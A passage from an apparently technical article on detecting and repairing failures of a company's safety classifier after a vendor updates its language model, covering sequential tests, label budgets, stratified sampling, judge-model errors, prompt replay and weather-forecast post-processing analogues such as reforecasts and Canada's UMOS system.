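Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' decisions after an alarm without any new labels, using conformal prediction, a method that gives each text a set of plausible labels. If the set contains only "safe" or only "unsafe", the system acts on that label. If it contains both or neither, the system abstains, and a company could send the text to a person. The method uses old labelled examples to set the threshold for including a label, so that the set contains the true label about 90% of the time. This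 percentage is called coverage.

After a shift, the old examples no longer represent the new texts. The usual remedy is to give more weight to old examples that resemble the new texts. Leong estimated the weights by training a simple model to tell old texts from new ones by their embeddings, then limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, reweighting failed without any visible error. The simple model could tell old texts from new ones perfectly, so it scored every old example as unlike the new texts and gave it the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they had the same effect as no reweighting. On real jailbreaks, Llama Guard's coverage had fallen from 89% to 54%, and reweighting raised it only to 56%.

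Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers each made old and new texts harder to tell apart, and the weights became useful again. Coverage on jailbreaks rose to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The method failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 numbers and for both models with 128. Leong measured the remedy's effect on coverage only for jailbreaks and did not measure how often the system abstained, which matters because a system that abstained on everything by listing both labels would have perfect coverage.

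Reweighting also assumes that similar texts are equally likely to be unsafe before and after the change. If the vendor's model starts giving a new kind of bad advice and the old examples contain nothing like it, a company needs new labels to detect the problem.

### Testing for harm as labels arrive

New labels usually arrive a few at a time, and engineers will want to check the results as they go. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that allows this. It ignores changes that do no harm and raises an alarm only when an error rate has risen by more than a chosen amount. For a corrector's miss rate, it could work like this:

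1. Choose the largest rise to tolerate, say one percentage point.
2. Label outputs from the old version and calculate an upper bound on the old miss rate. If the corrector missed 10 of 1,000 unsafe outputs, its miss rate was 1%, and the upper bound is about 1.8%.
3. Label outputs from the new version as they come in. After each batch, calculate a lower bound on the new miss rate, using a method whose bounds hold at every check at once.
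4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound passes the old upper bound plus the tolerance, here 2.8%.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the engineers check. The labels can arrive late, and the new error rate may change gradually rather than suddenly.

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed the difference between change and harm using a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred the images, drew zigzags over them or moved the digits slightly. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the 10 points they allowed, though it is probably the least disruptive of these changes to a person.

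The guarantee makes the test conservative. In the example above, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2% would probably never trigger an alarm, because 2% is below the 2.8% limit. If the rate rose to 5%, the test would need roughly 500 labelled unsafe outputs on average to detect the change, even with a well-chosen bound. Labelling more outputs from the old version helps by bringing the upper bound on the old miss rate closer to 1%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related test, the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in errors grows.

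When the error rate may be drifting, the test tracks the average rate since monitoring began, so a bad week can go unnoticed after months of good results. A company should start a new test whenever its probes detect a change. It can run a similar test on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the corrector's score and the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). A rise in the Brier score can show that the corrector has lost calibration even when its decisions at the threshold haven't changed.

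### Wind gusts across three model updates

*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to follow weather forecast corrections through real model updates. It compared eight ways of correcting the German weather service's wind gust forecasts with each other and with the uncorrected forecasts. The corrections were fitted to data from 2010 to 2015 and compared from 2016 to 2023 without refitting. During that period, the service made three updates that drastically changed the forecast model's systematic errors, in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021.

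Arnold and colleagues kept a shortlist of methods that might still be the best. Each day they compared the methods' errors and removed a method once there was enough evidence that another had done better on average since the start. A method could return if the evidence against it weakened. The procedure guarantees at least a 90% chance that the shortlist always includes the best methods.

On average across 166 stations, the uncorrected forecasts stopped being competitive first, most of the corrections followed, and two neural networks remained competitive throughout. Only about a third of the individual stations showed this pattern. At 55 stations, methods that had dropped out became competitive again towards the end of the period, and at another 55, at least one method dropped out and returned repeatedly. At the Kiel lighthouse, three corrections returned after long absences. A third neural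 network became competitive again at some stations after the 2021 update.

Averages can hide differences between a product's topics, so a company should compare correctors separately on, for example, medical and household questions. It also shouldn't discard an old corrector too quickly. One set of labelled outputs can test any number of correctors that score or block outputs, because each label describes the output, not the corrector. The company also has to track each corrector's error rates, because if an update made all the correctors worse by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same.

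### How many labels it takes

Arnold and colleagues had wind measurements to check every forecast against. A company has to pay for each label, and the miss rate is especially expensive to measure because only unsafe outputs count towards it. Suppose the old miss rate p is known, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to q, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a single test, the number of labelled unsafe outputs it needs is about

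n = (1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

For a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%, this gives (0.164 + 0.118)² / 0.0001, or about 800 unsafe outputs. The corrector would normally miss about 8 of these, and 16 if the rate had doubled, so the company would raise an alarm at 13 misses. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding 800 unsafe ones means labelling about 80,000 random outputs, which would take about 670 hours at 30 seconds each.

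| Rise in miss rate | Unsafe outputs needed | Random outputs at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 80,000 |
| 1% to 5% | 75 | 7,500 |
| 10% to 12% | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 10% to 20% | 70 | 7,000 |

These figures are too low if the old miss rate is itself an estimate. The company would then need about 1,800 unsafe outputs from each version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The false alarm rate is far easier to check, because detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 800 safe outputs and nearly every random output is safe.

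### Sampling more heavily at high scores

A company can find unsafe outputs much faster by labelling more of those that the corrector scores highly. It then has to weight the results, because the labelled outputs no longer represent all outputs. Suppose the model produces 100,000 outputs in a month, the corrector's threshold is 0.9, and the company can afford to label 2,000 of them. It has to save blocked outputs as well as delivered ones so that it can label both.

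| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Unsafe among labelled | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 1,500 | 300 | 180 | 5 | 900 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,000 | 500 | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,500 | 750 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 450 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

Each weight is the number of outputs in the row divided by the number labelled. The estimated total is 990 unsafe outputs, of which 90 scored below the threshold, so the miss rate is about 9%. Without the weights, the rate would have been 37 of 217, or 17%. A random sample of 2,000 would have contained only about 20 unsafe outputs, too few for a useful estimate. The same labels also show poor calibration, since only 7% of the labelled outputs that scored between 0.5 and 0.9 were unsafe.

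The bottom row could contain enough unsafe outputs to make the reported miss rate far too low. Finding none in a sample of 450 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.7%, or 600 unsafe outputs among the 90,000, which would make the real miss rate 43%. If the row contained 200 unsafe outputs, the sample would include none of them 37% of the time, and the company would then report a miss rate of 9% when the true rate was 24%. New kinds of unsafe output are likely to end up in this row after an update.

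*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this kind of sampling for online platforms and notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people make the final decisions. Unbiased means correct on average over many samples, so a company that has drawn only one could still get an estimate that is far off. To be 95% confident that the bottom row contains fewer than 100 unsafe outputs, the company would have to label about 2,700 outputs from it and find none unsafe. It could also use a second guard, trained on different data, to choose which low-scoring outputs to read.

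When the scores are informative, using them to choose which items to label reduces the number of labels needed. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) estimates what share of the paragraphs about wages its classifier found. Sampling equally from ten score ranges reduced the spread of these estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that also favours some items within each group. An item with four times the usual chance of selection then counts for a quarter as much. On a production model at Amazon that was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate as precisely as about 3,200 random ones. With 2,500 labels, matching the precision would have taken about 4.5 times as many random ones.

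Sampling by score can be worse than random sampling when the scores are bad. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that many neural networks are poorly calibrated, particularly classifiers for rare categories. On a small breast cancer dataset, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that choosing items by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, but combining scores with groups was 1.65 times as efficient. They often used the square root of the score or a similar adjustment to make the selection less extreme. An output at 0.90 is 90 times as likely to be chosen as one at 0.01 with the raw score, but about 9.5 times as likely with the square root, so more labels go to low-scoring outputs.

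### Errors in the labels

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. When unsafe outputs are rare, even a good labeller can badly distort the estimated miss rate. Suppose a labelling model recognizes 90% of unsafe outputs (its sensitivity) and 95% of safe ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 outputs with a 1% base rate, it correctly labels 900 as unsafe but also labels 4,950 safe outputs as unsafe. If the corrector actually misses 1% of unsafe outputs and stops 1% of safe ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's, its miss rate will appear to be 84%. Nearly all of those apparent misses are safe outputs that the corrector correctly let through. People should therefore check the "unsafe" labels before anyone calculates a miss rate.

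*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to remove this bias from a measured share when the labeller's accuracy is known. For the base rate,

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here 5.85% of outputs are labelled unsafe, and (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) gives the correct base rate of 1%. But if an update to the labelling model lowers its specificity to 94%, it will label 6.84% of the same outputs unsafe. With the old specificity, the formula will then give 2.2%, and the company will think the base rate has more than doubled.

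Labelling models can change far more than this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a reviewer of research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. The software around it kept working normally.

A labelling model may judge the new vendor model's outputs less accurately than the old one's, even if the labelling model itself hasn't changed. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version's true pass rate is two percentage points higher, but its measured pass rate is a quarter of a point lower because the judge is three points less sensitive to good answers from the new version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of accuracy figures for several models without justification. People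 need to label some outputs from both versions to measure the labelling model's accuracy on each.

A fixed set of outputs with human labels, like the one Li uses, can show whether the labelling model itself has changed. Missing answers need attention as well. In Li's experiments, a content filter stopped the judge from scoring three of about 1,500 ordinary answers, and dangerous outputs would probably trigger such filters much more often. Models that reason before answering can also reach their token limit before they give a score. Three reasoning models that Leong tested returned no valid safety score for any of 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens, but nearly all their answers were valid with 500. If the software records a blank answer as "safe", an update that makes the labelling model reason for longer could look like an improvement in safety.

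*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine labels with a few human ones, using a method that works even when the labelling model is poor. Suppose the model labels 5.9% of 10,000 outputs unsafe. On another 500 random outputs, it labels 6.0% unsafe and people label 1.2% unsafe. The model's rate is 4.8 points too high on those 500, so the estimated unsafe rate for the 10,000 is 5.9 − 4.8, or 1.1%. If an update makes the labelling model stricter, both of its figures rise by about the same amount, so the estimate barely changes. This works only if people keep labelling new random outputs after the update.

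Zhang and colleagues built this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and tried it on a small language model that answered questions. They used one human label and 15 machine labels at each step, and began adding harder questions at step 200. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 500, while the test using human labels alone raised one at step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. Both tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a company that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

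## Replaying saved prompts through the new version

Labels from live traffic arrive slowly, and in the meantime users see the corrector's mistakes. Weather services shorten a similar wait with reforecasts, running the new model on past dates for which they already have observations. A company can likewise replay saved prompts through the new version of the vendor's model and use the outputs to test and refit its corrector.

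### What forecasters gained from reforecasts

Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen (2006), in *Reforecasts*, ran a 1998 version of the US global weather model, with a coarse grid of about 200 km, for every day since 1979. For each day they made 15 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble and each forecast a member.

To predict rain, the researchers found the 75 past dates on which the model's rainfall forecast for the surrounding region was most similar to the current one, then checked how much rain had fallen. If more than 10 mm fell on 50 of those dates, they forecast a 67% chance of more than 10 mm. This also corrects local errors. The model's smoothed terrain left out the mountains that shelter Medford, Oregon, so the model usually predicted too much rain there. Less rain had fallen on the matching dates than the model predicted, which lowered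 the corrected forecast.

From January to March of 2002 and 2003, these forecasts were much more skilful than those of the operational US ensemble, which had a finer grid. The advantage was greatest for heavy rain, at least 25 mm in a day. Most of the gain came from distinguishing better between wet and dry situations, which forecasters call resolution. Retraining a safety corrector on replayed outputs might produce that kind of gain, but changing its threshold can't.

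The archive's length mattered most for rare events. Using 24 years of reforecasts instead of three helped little for 2.5 mm of rain but notably for 25 mm, because a short archive contains few similarly heavy events. A short archive can also give a poor estimate of a model's average error. Near Kansas City, single-year estimates of the temperature bias usually varied by more than the bias itself. However, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, found that short-range temperature forecasts could be corrected without a long archive.

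Glahn (2008), in a reply also titled *Reforecasts*, objected that Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen had compared their corrected forecasts only with uncorrected ones. He argued that they had not shown that 25 years of forecasts from an old, coarse model were more useful than about five years from the operational model, even if the operational model had changed a little during that time. The objection still has some merit, since Vannitsem and colleagues note that for rare events, a long archive that spans several model versions may be better than a short reforecast from the latest one.

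### What they cost and who runs them now

Forecasters face this choice because reforecasts take a lot of computing. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen used a cluster of personal computers that cost about $90,000. They estimated that 16 years of reforecasts with a reduced version of an operational model would take as much computing as six months of the full forecasts. A later US archive, which Hamill, Bates and colleagues (2016) document in *A Description of the 2nd-Generation NOAA Global Ensemble Reforecast Data Set*, depended on a supercomputer grant. For the next generation, Hamill, Alcott and colleagues proposed in *A recommended reforecast configuration for the NCEP GEFS* to cover 20 years but run reforecasts only every fifth day, twice on that day with five members each time. Even this would have added about 50% to the ensemble's computing.

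The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) continually computes reforecasts with its current model. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, for forecasts up to 46 days ahead, every second day it reruns the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years, with 11 members for each. That is 220 runs every two days, slightly more than the 202 needed for the live forecasts. The first reforecasts with the present version ran on May 13, 2026, the day after it went into service.

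ECMWF needs so many runs because it also warns of extreme weather. It judges how unusual a forecast is by comparing it with reforecasts for the same place and time of year. According to ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate*, each comparison uses 1,980 values, up from 500 before 2015, and the larger number reduces random error at the extremes.

The US service builds one large archive for each major version. Version 12 of its global ensemble went live in September 2020 with reforecasts for 1989 to 2019, as Guan, Zhu and colleagues describe in *GEFSv12 Reforecast Dataset for Supporting Subseasonal and Hydrometeorological Applications*. Most have five members, compared with 31 in the live forecasts, to save computing. Version 12 was still in service in June 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026).

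The replay has to use the same version that will go into service. Fu and Barton (2025), in *GEFSv13 updates*, report that the reforecast for GEFS version 13 suffered crashes, bugs in the model's code and a wave setting left switched off. By then, developers had also updated the model they planned to put into service. They decided to redo the reforecast with that model, because using the same one is "crucial for model calibration". A replay on a vendor's preview would likewise calibrate the corrector to the wrong model if the vendor changed the model before release.

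### Building the prompt archive

A company can avoid the choice that Glahn described, because it can afford to replay its whole archive of prompts on the new version itself. With 100 tokens in and 300 out per request, 12,000 prompts would cost about $38 at GPT-6 Sol's prices in September 2026. Labelling the outputs at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours. For weather services, the forecasts are the expensive part, because they already have the observations.

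The archive might look like this:

| Prompts | Number | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 10,000 | Estimating the product's error rates |
| Past failures | 500 | Checking whether known faults have returned |
| Rare hazards | 1,500 | Measuring misses on subjects that seldom come up |

The random prompts work for common subjects, as three years of reforecasts did for light rain. Dangerous subjects are rarer, like heavy rain, and even 10,000 random prompts may include only a handful about mixing cleaning products. Staff can collect more of these prompts from older traffic or write them. Many near-copies of one prompt add little, as do consecutive days of similar weather. Engineers should report error rates for the three groups separately, because a combined rate would depend mostly on how many prompts they chose to put in each.

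For each prompt, the company should save everything needed to repeat the request: the model name and date, the sampling temperature and other settings, the system prompt, and any documents or tool results the model received. It should also save the old output, the corrector's score and decision, the label, and the version of the labelling policy.

Hamill, Alcott and colleagues show that the errors of short-range US weather reforecasts changed in 2011, when the system that supplied their starting conditions changed. Similarly, if a company rewrites its system prompt in the same week as the vendor's update, a replay with the new system prompt will mix the effects of the two changes. Engineers can separate them by replaying the saved prompts once with the old system prompt and once with the new one. They should then refit the corrector on the outputs from the new system prompt, because those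 match what users will get.

### From replay to a new fit

With the archive in place, the replay can go as follows:

1. Set aside about a third of the prompts for a final test, before anyone sees the new outputs. Keep near-copies of a prompt, and all prompts from one conversation, on the same side of the split.
2. Send all the prompts to the exact version that will serve users, and run the unchanged corrector on the outputs.
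3. Compare the corrector's decisions on the old and new outputs, and use the differences to decide which new outputs people should read first.
4. Label those outputs and a weighted sample of the rest.
5. Refit the corrector on the labelled outputs from the other two-thirds of the prompts.
6. Run both the old fit and the new one on the prompts set aside, and switch only if the new fit does better.

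Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen took a similar precaution when testing their method. To forecast a date, they searched for matches only in other years, so they never used a storm to predict itself. Refitting a corrector on one wording of a question about bleach and testing it on another would be the equivalent mistake.

### When decisions flip

Step 3 needs a measure of how much has changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper about the cost and safety of deployed language models, propose a simple one. Let g_old(x) be the outcome that the old version of a system chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person, and g_new(x) the outcome under the new version. Then

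D = probability that g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

With a blocking corrector, the system either delivers an output or blocks it. D is the share of requests for which that decision changes.

Suppose the company replays its 10,000 random prompts. The old version gave 500 unsafe outputs, of which the corrector missed 50. It also blocked 150 safe ones, so it made 200 errors in all, or 2%. With the new version, 400 decisions flip, so D is 4%. After labelling, the flips look like this:

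| Decision | Old output | New output | Prompts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, now delivered | Unsafe | Safe | 140 | Right both times |
| Blocked, now delivered | Safe | Safe | 60 | False alarm removed |
| Blocked, now delivered | Unsafe | Unsafe | 40 | New miss |
| Delivered, now blocked | Safe | Unsafe | 120 | Right both times |
| Delivered, now blocked | Safe | Safe | 30 | New false alarm |
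| Delivered, now blocked | Unsafe | Unsafe | 10 | Miss removed |

If the other 9,600 decisions are right or wrong exactly as before, the update has created 70 errors and removed 70. The overall error rate is still 2%, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would see no change. But misses have risen from 50 to 80, and false alarms have fallen from 150 to 120. The new version produces 480 unsafe outputs, so the miss rate has risen from 10% to 17%.

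Abbas and colleagues point out that a flip is not in itself a failure, and 260 of the 400 here are correct responses to a changed output. People have to read the new outputs to find out which. They should start with the 240 that the corrector used to block and now delivers, because that group contains all the new misses among the flips. At 30 seconds each, that takes two hours. The 160 newly blocked outputs can wait, since a mistake there denies a user an answer but lets nothing dangerous through. In a larger archive, a sample of them would be enough. If a refusal could do harm, as in a product that gives first-aid advice, reviewers should treat both groups as urgent.

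Abbas and colleagues note that D can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. In the example, the corrector delivers 9,240 outputs both before and after the update. If 100 of those had gone from safe to unsafe without raising their scores, D would still be 4%, but misses would have risen to 180. Step 4 therefore includes a sample of outputs whose decisions did not flip. The sample should include many outputs from the hazard prompts, where missed unsafe answers are most likely.

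Some flips happen without any update, because the model's wording is partly random. If 6% of prompts lead to outputs that the corrector blocks in half of all runs, two runs of the same version will differ on 3% of prompts. To measure this, engineers should send the archive through the old version twice while it is still available. If those two runs differ on 3% of prompts, a D of 4% for the new version is unremarkable.

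Even then, the kinds of flip can show that something has changed. On random prompts, ordinary variation should create and remove misses about equally often. In the example, it would have had to create 40 and remove only 10, which has about a 1 in 84,000 chance of happening. Comparing the same prompts under both versions gives much stronger evidence than comparing two separate samples of traffic.

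### Which old labels still count

If the policy is the same, old labels on prompts still apply after an update, and so do labels on outputs that the new version repeats word for word. Standard refusals and very short answers often repeat exactly, but long answers rarely do. In a conversation, the earlier turns have to match too, because an answer like "Yes, that's fine" may be safe after one question and dangerous after another.

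A person needs to label new outputs that nearly match old ones. "Never use the acid after bleach" and "Always use the acid after bleach" differ by one word, so software that copied labels between similar texts would make some of its worst mistakes on the outputs that matter. Software can still highlight what has changed, so that reviewers read one new sentence instead of a whole answer.

Old labeled outputs that the new version doesn't repeat can still help teach a guard model what dangerous text looks like. However, they no longer show how often the vendor's model produces such text or how the corrector will score it.

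### Where replay is weaker than a reforecast

In a saved conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers, so they may not make sense after the new model's answers. Suppose the old version told a user to clear a drain with acid, and the user asked how long to leave it in. If the new version never mentions acid, that question doesn't follow from its answer. Tests of weather models on past dates avoid this problem because forecasts don't change the weather, so a new model can start from the same conditions as the old one.

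Engineers can replay only the first turn of a saved conversation, but this won't reveal dangers that emerge later. They can also keep the old model's replies in the history and ask the new version for only the next one. Such mixed histories will seldom occur in service, except in conversations already under way when the model changes. Or they can have another language model play the user, but the results then depend on how realistically it does so. Using the saved history is probably the best default, with some simulated conversations on the most dangerous subjects.

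Users also adapt to a model by learning which wordings get a refusal and by bringing harder tasks if it handles them well, so saved prompts reflect habits formed with the old version. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions. A company can draw the fresh set from traffic in the first days after the switch.

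Past failures show where the old version went wrong, so they may contain few examples of the new version's faults. They can also make an update look better than it is. Suppose 200 prompts each produce an unsafe output half the time. If each runs once, about 100 will fail, and engineers will save those. If they replay the saved prompts on the same version, only about 50 outputs will be unsafe, and the model will appear to have halved its failures. The company can avoid this by running each saved prompt through the old version several more times and using those results as the baseline.

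Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen could use forecasts going back to 1979, but a company may have to delete its users' prompts after a few months. Prompts can contain names, illnesses and other private details, and replaying them sends those details to the vendor again. Abbas and colleagues argue that a company should govern an assistant's stored memory with rules on what goes in, where it came from, how long it stays and how to delete it. A prompt archive needs the same kind of rules. Removing details such as names, ages or medications helps protect privacy, but it can change the model's answer. For rare hazards, prompts written by staff are the safest to keep for years. Engineers will need to replace the random prompts regularly, and they should check that deletions haven't removed most of the examples on one subject, such as health.

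### When replay can begin

Weather services usually let users prepare before an upgrade. ECMWF announced in *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026) that the new model was running alongside the old one, with test data available from February 18. It switched models on May 12 (*Confirmation*, 2026), so users had 12 weeks to test their own systems.

One of those systems was ECMWF's own AI forecasting model, which takes its starting conditions from the system being upgraded. Like a safety corrector, it had learned from the old version's output. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the new starting conditions made its forecasts worse. They retrained it before the switch on five months of data from early versions of the upgrade, and the retrained model did better with the new conditions than its predecessor. But some measures of its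 error in Arctic surface temperatures were 30% worse than before the upgrade. Chantry and colleagues expect more data, covering more of the year, to help. A company that replays its saved prompts on a preview can likewise expect most of its remaining errors to be on subjects its archive barely covers.

Vendors offer similar overlaps when they keep the old snapshot available after releasing a new one. With six months' notice, a company can replay, label and refit without rushing while the old snapshot serves its users. Google gives two weeks' notice for its "latest" names. If the new model is already available under its own name, that is enough time to replay everything, but perhaps only enough to label the flips and the hazard prompts.

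After a silent update, replay can't begin until the company detects the change. By then the old version may be gone, in which case engineers can compare the new outputs only with saved ones. They should replay the hazard prompts first, because even 1,500 requests take little time and people can start reviewing the newly delivered outputs the same day.

If engineers replayed the saved prompts on a preview, they should also send a few hundred of them to the final version after the switch, which is enough to reveal a large difference. If many more decisions flip between the preview and the final version than between two runs of the preview, the vendor has probably changed something since the preview, and the engineers should replay the whole archive.

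## Refitting when little data from the new version exists

After a replay, a company has a few labelled outputs from the new version of the vendor's model and many from the old one. The old outputs describe the wrong version, but a corrector fitted only on the few new ones would partly fit noise. Weather services face the same problem every time they upgrade a forecasting model, and they have tested several ways to combine old and new data.

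### When new data alone are enough

Suppose an upgrade shifts a weather model's forecasts by d degrees on average. If forecasters keep the old correction, the shift adds d² to their mean squared error. If they fit a new correction on n new cases, chance errors in the fit add about kσ²/n. Here k is how many numbers they fit (one for an average bias, two for a straight line), and σ is the typical size of the daily error that no correction can remove. A fit on new data alone therefore does better once

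n > kσ² / d²

With σ = 2.5 °C, it takes roughly this many new cases:

| Shift caused by the upgrade | 1 fitted number | 2 fitted numbers | 11 fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 70 | 140 | 760 |
| 0.5 °C | 25 | 50 | 275 |
| 1.0 °C | 6 | 13 | 70 |

These figures are somewhat low, because the formula is too optimistic when n is close to k and because consecutive days have similar weather. They still show that a simple correction needs only a week or two of new data after a large shift, while an equation with ten predictors may need two years after a small one.

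### Canada's updateable MOS

Wilson and Casati (2020), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output*, recount that Canada introduced its first MOS products in 1986 but had replaced them all with perfect prog by 1989, because model changes had become more frequent and a second forecast model had doubled the work. By the mid-1990s, the perfect prog forecasts were so poor, especially at short range, that the researchers had to find another method.

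Laurence Wilson and Marcel Vallée designed Canada's updateable model output statistics (UMOS) system, which went into service in September 2000. They also tried a Kalman filter, which adjusts a correction's coefficients a little after each new error. They chose UMOS because it also worked for forecasts made in categories, such as cloud amount, handled many predictors easily and was simpler to run.

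UMOS stores running totals instead of individual cases. Take the town whose five forecasts gave a MOS slope of 0.86. The forecasts add up to 100, the observations to 107, the squared forecasts to 2,250, and the products of each forecast and its observation to 2,355. These totals and the number of cases are enough to recover the slope:

b = (2,355 − 100 × 107/5) / (2,250 − 100²/5) = 215/250 = 0.86

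To add a day's data, the system adds one number to each total. It keeps separate totals for each version of the forecast model, so it can combine versions by taking a weighted sum of their totals. It refits the equations about once a week, which lets the forecasts adjust in small steps.

The weights follow four rules, with these values for temperature:

- Ignore the new version until it has at least 30 cases.
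- Then give each new case a weight of up to 1.6.
- Weight the old cases so that all the weights add up to 300, the number Wilson and Vallée considered necessary for a stable equation.
- Drop the old cases once there are 300 new ones.

For rain, the limits are 35 and 350 cases because experiments showed that the rain equations took longer to stabilize. If the model changes again before the new version has enough cases, the system keeps data from more than one old version and weights the old versions equally.

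In a simplified form, the weight of each old case is

w_old = (300 − w_new × n_new) / n_old

With 100 new cases weighted at 1.6 each, the new version contributes 160 effective cases. That leaves 140 for the old version. If the old version has 600 cases, each gets a weight of 0.23. The table shows how the blend changes over time. Its last column assumes that the old model was 3 °C too cold, that the new one has no bias, and that the correction only adds the average error.

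| New cases | Weight of each | Weight of each of 600 old cases | Correction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | 0 | Full | 3.0 °C |
| 35 | 1.6 | 0.41 | 2.4 °C |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 1.4 °C |
| 150 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.6 °C |
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 0 °C |

The right correction is zero throughout, so the blend is still 1.4 °C too warm after 100 cases. Pooling all 700 cases equally would make it 2.6 °C too warm. But the average of 35 new cases would typically be within about 0.4 °C of the right correction. For a correction this simple and a shift this large, blending is a mistake. Wilson and Vallée needed blending because their equations used several predictors selected from a long list, and 35 cases are too few to select them reliably.

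Stauffer's *The Austrian updateable model output statistic system (A-UMOS)* describes an adaptation for 1,045 sites that uses new cases only once there are 50 of them, then applies a factor of 1.66 to them. It fits the warm and cold halves of the year separately, so collecting 300 cases for each takes about two years. Stauffer therefore warns that the system can't take on a new model version every year. OpenAI moved chat-latest to a new model four times in about five months, so a company that collected labels this slowly would never finish a transition.

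Stauffer also warns that reducing the weight of old data gradually removes rare events from the fit, which matters more for safety. If a company's only 20 examples of advice to mix cleaning products came from the old version, a weight of 0.23 would leave fewer than five effective examples. The company could keep rare hazards at full weight while reducing the weight of ordinary old outputs. It would then have to recalibrate the scores, because hazards would make up too large a share of the weighted training data.

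### The 2001 upgrade and its aftermath

The first model change after UMOS became operational came on September 11, 2001, when the Canadian Meteorological Centre changed how its regional model simulated the land surface. The old and new versions had run in parallel for about six weeks, which added about 35 cases from the new version to several hundred from the old. The first equations issued with the new model therefore already used some of its output.

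The developers checked the results on three weeks of later forecasts at 222 stations. The raw model was still too cold, especially near the warmest time of day, and perfect prog had much the same bias. UMOS was slightly too warm, with a smaller bias than either. It was overcorrecting, which is what would happen if the upgrade had reduced the cold bias but the blend still relied mostly on old data. Even so, its temperature forecasts explained 2% to 3% more of the variance in the observations than perfect prog did. For rain, it was slightly better than perfect prog during the first 18 hours and about the same after that.

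For wind, UMOS was more accurate overall but predicted light winds too often, so the software that wrote the public forecasts mentioned wind too often. A refitted safety corrector could cause similar problems in any software that uses its scores, such as a rule that sends everything scored above 0.5 to a reviewer.

Deciding whether the new cases had helped requires comparing the updated equations with equations fitted only on data from the old model, rather than with perfect prog. Vallée and Wilson made this comparison for the following winter in *Updateable Model Output Statistics*. They updated one set of equations every week with data from the new model and fitted the other only on data from the old one. They ran both on the new model's output from January 3 to April 2, 2002, always testing the updated equations on the week after each refit.

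The equations fitted only on old data overcorrected the temperature bias. When predicting which of four categories the cloud amount would fall in, the blended equations were right more often at all 16 forecast ranges, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and by 1.3 on average. With new data included, the temperature equations also relied more often on the model's own surface temperature, which the upgrade had improved. Changing only an offset would have missed that gain.

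UMOS ran for about 25 years. Its successor, PROGNOS, went into service on July 23, 2025, according to the Meteorological Service of Canada's *Chronology of changes to the Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS)* (2025). Environment and Climate Change Canada kept both systems' forecasts available so that users could switch before UMOS's planned retirement that October. PROGNOS still fits MOS equations by linear regression, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global Deterministic Prediction System (GDPS) statistically post-processed by PROGNOS-MLR* (2025).

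Teakles, Baik and colleagues (2017) explain in *PROGNOS* that UMOS had become hard to adapt to frequent model updates. UMOS stored running totals, which were efficient but worked only for linear methods. The main design change in PROGNOS was to keep each station's full record, so that developers could reweight individual cases or try a different method. A company should likewise keep the labelled outputs, where its privacy rules allow, because it can't retrain a guard model on totals.

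### Several years of data or the last 40 days

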